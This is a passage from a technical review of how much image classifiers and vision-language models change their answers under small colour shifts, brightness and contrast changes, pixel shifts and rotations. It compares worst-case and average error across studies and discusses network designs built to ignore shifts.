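| CIFAR-10 networks | 5 | 94.6% | 72.4% | 56.5% |
| Face detector | 3 | 87.8% | 78.9% | 70.5% |
| Face detector | 5 | 87.8% | 51.6% | 17.4% |

On MNIST, the random search tried 10,000 chains and each evolutionary run tried 1,000. The 12.2% is the lowest result from six evolutionary runs per network, averaged over six networks, so the evolutionary search tried 6,000 chains per network. It was still clearly more efficient, since a typical run took about 310 trials to find a chain more damaging than 99.9% of random ones.

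Most random chains did little harm to the MNIST network, and only a small share damaged it severely. An average over random colour changes would therefore have made the network look quite safe.

These results don't by themselves show vulnerability to *small* changes, because several of the elementary changes are large. For example, adding 120 levels to the red channel shifts it by almost half its scale. Moderate changes also compound when they are chained, so applying a brightness factor of 1.4 three times multiplies brightness by 2.7.

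Solarising damages MNIST images especially badly because the digits are white on black. At most of the listed thresholds, it turns the white strokes black and leaves the background black, so only the strokes' grey edges remain visible. Even a plain photographic negative, which a person can read easily, reduced accuracy to 43.6%. The face detector tended to fail when the chain of transformations had hidden or damaged features such as the nose, so some of its failures may be due to lost information.

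Training on damaging chains removed most of the weakness. Volpi and Murino repeatedly searched for such chains during training and added them to the changes applied to the training pictures. Accuracy under the evolutionary search rose to 97.7% on MNIST and 91.3% on CIFAR-10, with no loss of clean accuracy. Training on random chains gave 92.7% and 86.2%.

### A separate colour shift for each picture

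Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, searched for a damaging colour change for each picture separately. They described each pixel by its hue, saturation and value, where value is the largest of its red, green and blue numbers. They then shifted the hue and saturation of all pixels by the same amounts and left value alone:

$$h' = (h + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad s' = \text{clip}(s + \delta_S,\, 0,\, 1).$$

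Hue and saturation are both scaled from 0 to 1. The search tried up to 1,000 random shifts per picture and stopped at the first that fooled the network. Each trial drew the hue shift from the whole colour wheel. The limit on the saturation shift started at zero and grew by 0.001 per trial, so the search tended to find failures with small saturation shifts.

The accuracy of VGG16, a CIFAR-10 network, fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first trial, which changed only the hue, made it misclassify more than 14% of pictures. A network trained to resist adversarial noise did little better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. Adding colour-shifted pictures to VGG16's training raised its accuracy under the search to 69.1%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures to 89.9%.

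This range is large. A random hue shift moves colours a quarter of the way round the colour wheel on average, and by the last trials the saturation shift could turn a picture grey. Hosseini and Poovendran aimed to keep the object recognisable rather than the change small, because they reasoned that people identify objects more by shape than by colour.

Assuming that a colour shift leaves an image's class unchanged is reasonable for CIFAR-10, whose classes include ships, trucks and dogs. It is riskier for ImageNet, which has separate classes for lemons and oranges and for red and grey foxes. Keeping HSV value constant doesn't keep apparent brightness constant either. Pure yellow (255, 255, 0) and pure blue (0, 0, 255) have the same value, but yellow looks much lighter, so a hue shift can alter the pattern of light and dark that outlines an object.

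### Recent models

Recent photometric tests of large models mostly measure average accuracy. Liu and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers built on two of these models, DINOv2 and CLIP, over brightness and contrast ranges meant to reflect realistic editing.

| Model and pictures | Clean accuracy | Average under brightness changes | Average under contrast changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 86.6% | 85.7% | 86.4% |
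| CLIP, ImageNet | 68.4% | 66.3% | 67.3% |
| DINOv2, Food101 | 94.1% | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| CLIP, Food101 | 92.0% | 88.4% | 90.9% |

These small average drops are compatible with very different worst cases. DINOv2's loss of 0.9 points on ImageNet could mean that about 1% of pictures fail at every brightness setting, or that 9% fail at a tenth of the settings. The average error is only a lower bound on the worst-case error, so DINOv2's worst-case error under brightness changes is at least 14.3%.

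Liu and colleagues measure the worst case over the range for the lists of numbers that these models produce. For each picture, they find the smallest ball that contains the lists for all its altered versions. The ball's radius is 0 if the alterations have no effect, and its maximum is 1. Under brightness and contrast changes, the radius was smaller for DINOv2 than for a CLIP model of the same design and size. Average accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the radius grew. But the radius can't replace a count of failures, because whether a label changes depends on whether the list crosses a boundary between labels, which can happen even when the list moves only a little and may not happen when it moves a lot.

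Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models on several kinds of alteration, including random colour changes, without limiting the size of the changes. The overall failure rates also cover masks, inserted objects and changes of artistic style, so they provide little information about vulnerability to small colour changes.

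### Combining changes

Real pictures often change in several ways at once. *CARBEN* (2022), a public leaderboard for combined changes, gives the examples of a camera's aperture, which alters brightness, and a lens filter, which alters hue and saturation. Combining changes multiplies the number of cases to test.

Combining two changes may also cause failures that neither causes alone, as rotations combined with shifts do on MNIST. Pei and colleagues tested combinations of blur, brightness and shifts on MobileNet. The combinations caused more violations than the product of the separate counts, so the researchers concluded that combining changes creates new failures.

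That comparison is too weak to support the conclusion. Suppose 23 of the 200 brightness settings and 61 of the 400 shifts change a picture's label. The product, 1,403, counts only the pairs in which *both* changes would cause a failure alone. If a pair fails whenever *either* change would, the count is

$$200 \times 400 - 177 \times 339 = 19{,}997.$$

The combined count could therefore be far above the product without a single new kind of failure.

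Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*. They searched for damaging changes of hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast, first separately and then together. Each search followed the gradient for ten steps per change. The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. The third is a noise-trained network that the researchers trained further on combined changes, including adversarial noise.

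| Change | Range | Standard | Noise-trained | Trained on combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.1% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Hue | whole colour wheel | 50.9% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| Saturation | 0.7 to 1.3 times | 72.5% | 58.4% | 58.1% |
| Contrast | 0.7 to 1.3 times | 71.8% | 55.9% | 58.1% |
| Brightness | up to 51 levels | 69.2% | 53.6% | 57.7% |
| Rotation | up to 10 degrees | 68.2% | 51.0% | 56.5% |
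| All five | as above | 20.6% | 9.0% | 38.9% |

The separate searches fooled the standard network on 34.3%, 4.9%, 5.9%, 9.5% and 12.2% of the pictures it had labelled correctly. Together they fooled it on at most 66.8% of these pictures, because some pictures may be counted more than once. The combined search fooled it on 72.9%, so the network misclassified at least 6.1% of the pictures only when the search combined changes. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the separate searches together reached at most 28.7% and the combined search reached 53.6%, so combined changes were needed for at least 24.9% of the pictures.

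For some of those pictures, the search may have missed a single change that causes an error. Ten gradient steps over the whole colour wheel made the CIFAR-10 network misclassify 14.4% of the pictures it had labelled correctly. That is hardly more than Hosseini and Poovendran achieved on a different network with one random hue shift. Each gradient step moved the hue by at least 45 degrees, so the search could easily skip a narrow range of damaging hues.

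The order of the changes matters too. If a pixel has the value 100, adding 20 and then multiplying by 1.2 gives 144, while multiplying first gives 140. Five changes can be applied in 120 orders. Hsiung and colleagues used the gradient to choose a damaging order as well. The standard ImageNet network's accuracy was then 20.6%, compared with 31.2% when the order was random.

With five parameters, grid search loses the advantage it has for rotations and shifts. When the changes were applied in a fixed order, the gradient search of Hsiung and colleagues found more failures than their grid search and needed much less computation. Their gradient search adjusted one kind of change at a time and fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 53.6% of pictures. Adjusting all five together fooled it on only 30.9%, perhaps because searching over more variables at once is harder.

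The combined figures cover hue changes of any size, so they don't measure vulnerability to five small changes. Hue alone accounts for 25 of the 55 points the standard network lost.

Noise training made the ImageNet network less accurate than the standard one under every change in the table. Its accuracy also fell more under brightness changes, even though it started lower. The effect was stronger on CIFAR-10, where brightness changes lowered accuracy by 3 points for a standard network and 10 for a noise-trained one. Training on combinations nearly doubled accuracy under all five changes, but clean accuracy was 16 points below that of the standard network.

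### Are geometric changes more harmful than photometric ones?

Hsiung and colleagues used the same network and search method to test both geometric and photometric changes. Rotations of up to 10 degrees lowered the standard ImageNet network's accuracy by 7.9 points, brightness changes of up to 51 levels lowered it by 6.9, and contrast changes of up to 30% lowered it by 4.3. Rotation did slightly more harm than brightness over these ranges, but the order might have been reversed if the tests had allowed rotations of only up to 5 degrees or brightness changes of up to 80 levels.

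Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, in *Beyond Lp Norms* (2021), compared 24 transformations, with 50 random settings of each per picture. Under the worst of the 50, the accuracy of an ImageNet network trained without augmentation fell from 68.4% to 21.4%, averaged over the 24. It averaged 21.0% for the eight geometric transformations and 33.7% for the two photometric ones, brightness and contrast. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a smaller network, the order reversed, at 37.2% for geometric changes and 18.6% for photometric ones. (The text of the paper attaches these group figures to the opposite datasets, but only this assignment fits its overall averages.)

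So neither geometric nor photometric changes are always more harmful, even within one study. The two weaknesses also seem largely separate. On ImageNet, training on one geometric transformation raised accuracy under the other geometric ones by an average of 10 points, but lowered it under photometric ones by 2. Training on either brightness or contrast changes raised accuracy under the other by 20 points, but did not affect accuracy under geometric transformations.

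Sehwag and colleagues also trained a single network on all 24 transformations, choosing one at random for each picture. Its average accuracy under the worst of 50 settings was 50.0%, and its clean accuracy rose to 71.8%. They never applied two of the transformations to the same test picture, so these results don't show that the network can handle combinations.

A fair comparison needs ranges that are equally small, but degrees and brightness levels have no common unit. Pixel distance might seem to provide one. Take a picture 32 pixels wide whose left half has the value 50 and whose right half has the value 200. Shifting the edge by one pixel changes one column in 32 by 150 levels, which is a root-mean-square change of

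$$\frac{150}{\sqrt{32}} \approx 26.5 \text{ levels}.$$

By this measure, the shift is equivalent to a brightness change of 26.5 levels. A one-pixel shift is equivalent to only 10 levels if the same picture is 224 pixels wide, and to zero on a blank picture.

Colour scientists have better measures for colour alone, such as CIEDE2000, which represents human perception of colour differences well, according to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021). But CIEDE2000 compares two colours at the same position, so, like pixel distance, it measures shifts poorly.

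A tester could instead match the two ranges by their effect on people, for example by ending each range where people's accuracy at naming the object has fallen by 2 percentage points.

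## Do larger and newer models have lower worst-case error?

Larger and newer models often have lower worst-case error, but not always. Under small shifts, the predictions of larger versions of a classifier usually change less often than those of smaller versions. Newer models trained on far more data are sometimes no more stable than ResNet-50, a design from 2015. Most of the evidence concerns shifts, the transformation whose effect on networks researchers understand best.

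### Why a one-pixel shift can change the label

A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, slides small filters across the picture and records how strongly each responds at every position. If the picture moves by one pixel, the responses move by one pixel too. Many networks end by averaging each filter's responses over the whole picture, which should remove any effect of position.

This reasoning fails because networks discard most of the responses. To save computation, many layers have a *stride* of 2, so they keep only every second response. Suppose a filter responds only when it is centred exactly on a sharp feature. In a row of seven positions, a layer that keeps positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 retains the response if the feature is at position 3 but loses it if the feature is at position 4.

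Blurring the responses before discarding any of them helps somewhat. The table follows an example in Azulay and Weiss's *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* The blur replaces each response with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours, with weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1.

| Step | Feature at position 4 | Sum | Feature at position 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
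| All responses | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| Stride of 2, no blur | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
| Blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| Blur, then stride of 2 | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| The same, then drop values below 5 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 6 |

With the blur, the sum after the stride is 8 in both cases. This is an example of the sampling theorem, by which keeping every second value loses nothing if the values contain no pattern that repeats every four positions or faster. But networks also apply thresholds, which sharpen the responses again. In the last row, the threshold restores the dependence on position that the blur had removed.

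The problem grows with each further stride of 2, which doubles the spacing between the remaining positions. For InceptionResNetV2, Azulay and Weiss put the final spacing at 60 pixels, so they expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 whole-pixel shifts.

They tested the explanation by training classifiers on the output of intermediate layers. With early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. They also trained a CIFAR-10 network without strides. Shifts did not affect its answers, and its accuracy was about 80%, similar to a network with strides. Removing strides takes too much computation to be practical on larger pictures. Adding blur to ImageNet networks helped only partly. The label still changed about 15% of the time when a shrunken picture on a black background moved by one pixel.

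Vision transformers, the other main family of classifiers, cut the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a list of numbers. This is a convolution with a stride equal to the patch width. A one-pixel shift moves a strip of every patch into the next one, so all the lists change.

Training could teach a network to ignore shifts, but perhaps only in pictures like those in the training set. Developers usually use randomly placed crops, so the network is trained on each picture at many offsets. But training only rewards right answers on the training pictures, which resemble one another. In ImageNet, almost every photograph of a Tibetan terrier is a centred close-up of the dog's face. A network can fit these pictures by learning to ignore shifts of centred close-ups, without learning to recognise a small terrier in a corner. On CIFAR-10, Azulay and Weiss found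 that training on shrunken, shifted pictures made a network steadier mainly at the picture sizes it had trained on. This agrees with their ImageNet result that labels almost never changed for pictures with close matches in the training set.

### Large models under moved crops

Training on enough pictures might leave few that are unfamiliar to a classifier. Shifman and Weiss tested this in 2024 by moving a 224-pixel square within each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, which were 256 pixels wide. The models included the tiny (T) and large (L) versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022; Open-CLIP, an openly released version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned pictures; and AFC, the network with provable invariance to wrap-around shifts.

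| Model | Clean accuracy | Label kept, up to 1 pixel | Label kept, up to 9 pixels | Implied worst-case error, 1 pixel | Implied worst-case error, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 86.45% | 69.78% | 23–37% | 23–53% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 89.79% | 75.18% | 22–32% | 22–47% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 94.35% | 85.65% | 17–22% | 17–31% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 93.45% | 84.16% | 16–22% | 16–32% |
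| Open-CLIP | 69.3% | 85.37% | 65.25% | 31–45% | 31–65% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 97.28% | 87.67% | 25–28% | 25–37% |

The "label kept" columns show one minus the label-change rate, so they are not accuracies. In the last two columns, the lower end of each range is the clean error, and the upper end is the clean error plus the label-change rate. These bounds hold provided that both figures describe the same pictures.

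The ranges of possible worst-case error can rank models differently than steadiness does. AFC is the steadiest model in the table, but its clean error of 25% is above ConvNeXt-L's highest possible worst-case error at one pixel. This comparison depends heavily on the accuracy figure used for AFC. Its developers reported 82.1% accuracy on the full validation set, which would put its worst-case error at roughly 18–21%, about the same as ConvNeXt-L's.

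Open-CLIP's poor result also needs some caution, because some of its instability may come from how Shifman and Weiss classified its images. They used a vote among the labels of the most similar images, whereas most of the other models had a trained linear classifier.

Shifman and Weiss state in their abstract that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the output for about 40% of pictures in state-of-the-art models, but this much higher figure concerns image search rather than classification. For each picture, they used the model to find the most similar one among 1,300 others of the same class, then checked whether any one-pixel shift changed the match. It did for 38% of pictures with DINOv2 and 43% with open-CLIP, while the labels changed for only 7% and 15%. Several terriers may be almost equally similar to a given terrier, so a tiny change can reorder them without affecting the label.

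Worst-case shifts also change labels much more often than random ones. A random shift of up to nine pixels changed DINOv2's label 4% of the time, but 16% of pictures had at least one shift in that range that changed the label.

### Networks designed to ignore shifts

Some researchers have removed the cause instead of training against it. In one method, adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), a layer compares the responses at odd-numbered positions with those at even-numbered positions and keeps the stronger set. In the example above, APS would keep the even positions when the feature is at position 4 and the odd positions when it is at position 3, so it would find the feature both times.

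AFC filters out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, and it replaces the thresholds with polynomials. A sharp threshold creates detail at arbitrarily high frequencies, which no finite grid can represent. Squaring a signal at most doubles its highest frequency, so the network can compute the square on a grid twice as fine and then filter out the frequencies that the coarser grid can't represent.

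The proofs for both methods cover only wrap-around shifts. When a crop moves, filters near the edge respond to the new content, which changes the averages over the picture. In APS, the new content can also change which set of positions is stronger.

*Alias-Free ViT* applies the filtering approach to transformers. It starts from XCiT, a transformer that compares whole feature maps rather than comparing every patch with every other patch, as ordinary attention does. XCiT compares two maps by multiplying them position by position and adding up the results. For the maps (0, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 1, 0), the total is 7, and it stays 7 if both maps move one place to the right. The redesigned network adds finer grids and filters around the remaining steps. Its developers also tried polynomial activation functions, but these lowered the accuracy of the small "Nano" version from 70.4% to 65.8%. They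 therefore kept the standard activation function and accepted slightly imperfect invariance.

They measured worst-case accuracy on grids of wrap-around shifts, up to 6 pixels in whole-pixel steps or 3 pixels in half-pixel steps.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Worst case, whole-pixel grid | Worst case, half-pixel grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano, standard | 70.4% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| XCiT-Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
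| XCiT-Small, standard | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| XCiT-Small, APS | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

The redesign removes nearly all the added error in both sizes. For XCiT-Small, it falls from 11.1 points to 0.5 on the whole-pixel grid.

The alias-free network also had the highest worst-case accuracy under moved crops of up to 6 pixels and sub-pixel shifts of up to one pixel, ahead of the standard and APS versions and three other transformers. Its design does not fully cover these tests, unlike the wrap-around grids on which its scores were near-perfect. ViT-Base, the largest network compared, has 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers), against 20 to 28 million for the others. It lost the most accuracy under moved crops but beat standard XCiT and two other designs under sub-pixel shifts, so a ranking from one kind of shift may not hold for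 another.

This robustness is expensive. Training XCiT-Small took 69 hours in its standard form, 98 with APS and 487 with the alias-free changes.

A change that needs far fewer resources is to average a network's features over the whole picture, as *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* does with VGG-16. This shrank the network from about 138 million parameters to 15 million. It also reduced the average accuracy lost when pictures were shifted from the centre by up to 50 pixels, from 9 points to 5. These losses are averaged over all pictures and shifts, so the loss under the worst shift for each picture could be much higher.

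The remaining errors fit the subsampling explanation closely. VGG-16's pooling layers act like strides because they keep one value from each small block of responses. In a simplified test on MNIST with blocks of 2, 3 or 4 pixels, accuracy recovered whenever the shift was a multiple of the block width and dropped in between. The lack of improvement under rotation and scaling is unsurprising, because these change the pattern the filters must match as well as its position.

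### Choosing the crop instead of changing the network

Shifman and Weiss propose a method that needs no new training. It scores every 140-pixel square inside a 224-pixel picture, using only that square's pixels, and passes the highest-scoring square to the classifier. If the picture moves by one pixel, nearly all the same squares are still in it with the same scores, so the classifier usually receives the same square. A fixed random filter can provide the scores, because they don't have to locate the object.

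There are $m = 224 - 140 + 1 = 85$ possible positions along each side. If the highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere, the chance that some shift of up to $\Delta$ pixels changes the chosen square is at most

$$1 - \left(\frac{m - 2\Delta}{m + 2\Delta}\right)^2.$$

This is 9% for one pixel and 58% for nine. Labels change less often than that, because a good classifier often gives two different squares the same label. With a random filter in front of DINOv2, the label-change rate fell from 6.6% to 1.3% at one pixel and from 15.8% to 10.1% at nine. Clean accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%, because the classifier receives less of the picture.

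The effect on worst-case error is less certain. At one pixel, it is between 17.3% and 18.7% with the method and between 15.9% and 22.4% without it, based on these figures. The method lowers the upper bound, but plain DINOv2 could still have the lower error. The bound also covers only whole-pixel shifts.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of classifiers mostly report averages. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* gives the accuracy of two ImageNet networks on a fixed set of transformed pictures.

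| Network | Clean | Crop | Rotation | Affine | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 72.6% | 67.7% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 80.0% | 78.9% |

ConvNeXt-B, the newer and larger network, is more accurate than ResNet-50 in every column. Relative to its own clean accuracy, it loses less than ResNet-50 under cropping and rotation but slightly more under affine changes and scaling. Worst-case error is at least as high as average error, so ConvNeXt-B's worst-case error over the rotations tested is at least 25% and could be far higher.

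Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words, have had more demanding tests. A yes-or-no or multiple-choice question makes them behave like classifiers, even though they have no fixed list of labels. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) show Qwen2.5-VL-7B a picture and ask whether it contains two monarch butterflies. The model answers "yes", but changes its answer to "no" after a wrap-around shift of two pixels. The probability of "yes" varies widely from one offset to the next, so the changed answer is not the result of a small shift in probability between two nearly tied options.

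Rosenfeld and colleagues measured how often a single change alters the model's answer and how many images have at least one change that alters it. The second measure is a label-change rate, found by a small grid search. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, used the same two measures on newer models. Both studies shifted images horizontally with wrap-around, in eight steps of up to 16 pixels, and rotated them 30 degrees either way. The NaturalBench figures below come from Rosenfeld and colleagues, and the SEEDBench figures come from Wani and colleagues.

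| Model | Questions | Changed by an average shift | Changed by at least one shift | Changed by at least one rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | NaturalBench | 4% | 11% | 14% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | NaturalBench | 5% | 14% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | NaturalBench | 8% | 24% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | NaturalBench | 6% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | NaturalBench | 8% | 19% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | NaturalBench | 7% | 17% | 16% |
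| Qwen3-VL 2B | SEEDBench | 6% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemma-3 4B | SEEDBench | 10% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3 12B | SEEDBench | 15% | 36% | 34% |

Eight shifts cover only a few of the possible shifts of up to 16 pixels, so the true rates are probably higher. The rotation column is harder to interpret because rotating a picture by 30 degrees can change the right answer to a question such as whether a squirrel is climbing up.

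LLaVA-1.5, one of the oldest models in the table, has the lowest rate for shifts. This may be partly because it shrinks every picture to 336 pixels, which turns a 16-pixel shift in a picture 1,024 pixels wide into a shift of about 5 pixels. The models were therefore effectively tested on different shifts, so comparisons between families are weak. The figures for GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) and Gemini 2.0 Flash come from only 560 pictures and have a margin of error of about 3 points. Several newer generations have since replaced both models.

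Average accuracy reveals almost none of this vulnerability. The counts that Wani and colleagues give for Qwen3-VL 2B show that shifts lowered its accuracy only from 61.7% to 61.4%, because nearly as many wrong answers became right as right answers became wrong. Yet at least one shift changed the answer for 17% of pictures.

Wani and colleagues conclude that robustness does not improve with scale. Their summary figures combine all the changes they tested, including text such as "Answer is B" written across the picture, which is a different kind of attack. Their separate figures for Gemma-3 support the conclusion, where the 12B model is more accurate than the 4B (53% against 47%) but less steady under shifts, rotation and scaling. However, the detailed counts for the 4B model imply an accuracy of 23%, about what guessing among four options would give, so the Gemma-3 scoring may contain an error.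 Rosenfeld and colleagues found the opposite in the Qwen2.5-VL family, where the 7B model was steadier than the 3B.

The only photometric evidence in either study comes from just 100 pictures. Brightness and contrast changes altered Qwen3-VL 2B's answer in at most 1.8% of cases, compared with 8% for blur. These figures are also averages, so they don't measure worst-case error.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tests a related skill, recognizing whether one image is a rotated or scaled copy of another. Even leading models did badly on sketches and unfamiliar symbols, and rotation was the hardest case. The test doesn't measure label stability, because a model could fail it and still name a rotated object correctly.

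### Size, data or design?

There is fairly clear evidence that larger classifiers have lower worst-case error. ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-L share a design and were both trained only on ImageNet, but the label changed within nine pixels for 25% of pictures with ConvNeXt-T and 14% with the larger ConvNeXt-L. In the standard XCiT networks, added error on the whole-pixel grid fell from 19.5 points for Nano to 11.1 for Small. In 2023 tests by Wang and colleagues that combined rotation, shift and scaling, ResNet-101 did far better than ResNet-34, although the two may also have differed in training. For vision-language models, results conflict between the two families with usable figures.

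Training on more data seems to help less than its advocates hoped. DINOv2 was trained on far more images than ConvNeXt-L, but the two are equally robust within sampling error. Open-CLIP, trained on two billion images, is no more robust than ResNet-50. However, none of these studies trains the same network on different amounts of data, and the models also differ in design, size and training method. More data may have helped DINOv2, but this comparison can't isolate the effect.

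Design has the largest effect on shifts. AFC, a modified ConvNeXt-T, cut label changes within nine pixels from 25% to 12%, slightly more than moving up to ConvNeXt-L did. Moving to the larger network also raised clean accuracy, whereas AFC's was lower in the same test. The difference was much larger for wrap-around shifts, where going from XCiT-Nano to XCiT-Small removed less than half of the added error and the alias-free design removed almost all of it.

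None of these designs addresses rotation. Engstrom and colleagues showed with worst-of-ten training that the training method can greatly affect worst-case error under rotation, even when model size, data and design stay fixed.
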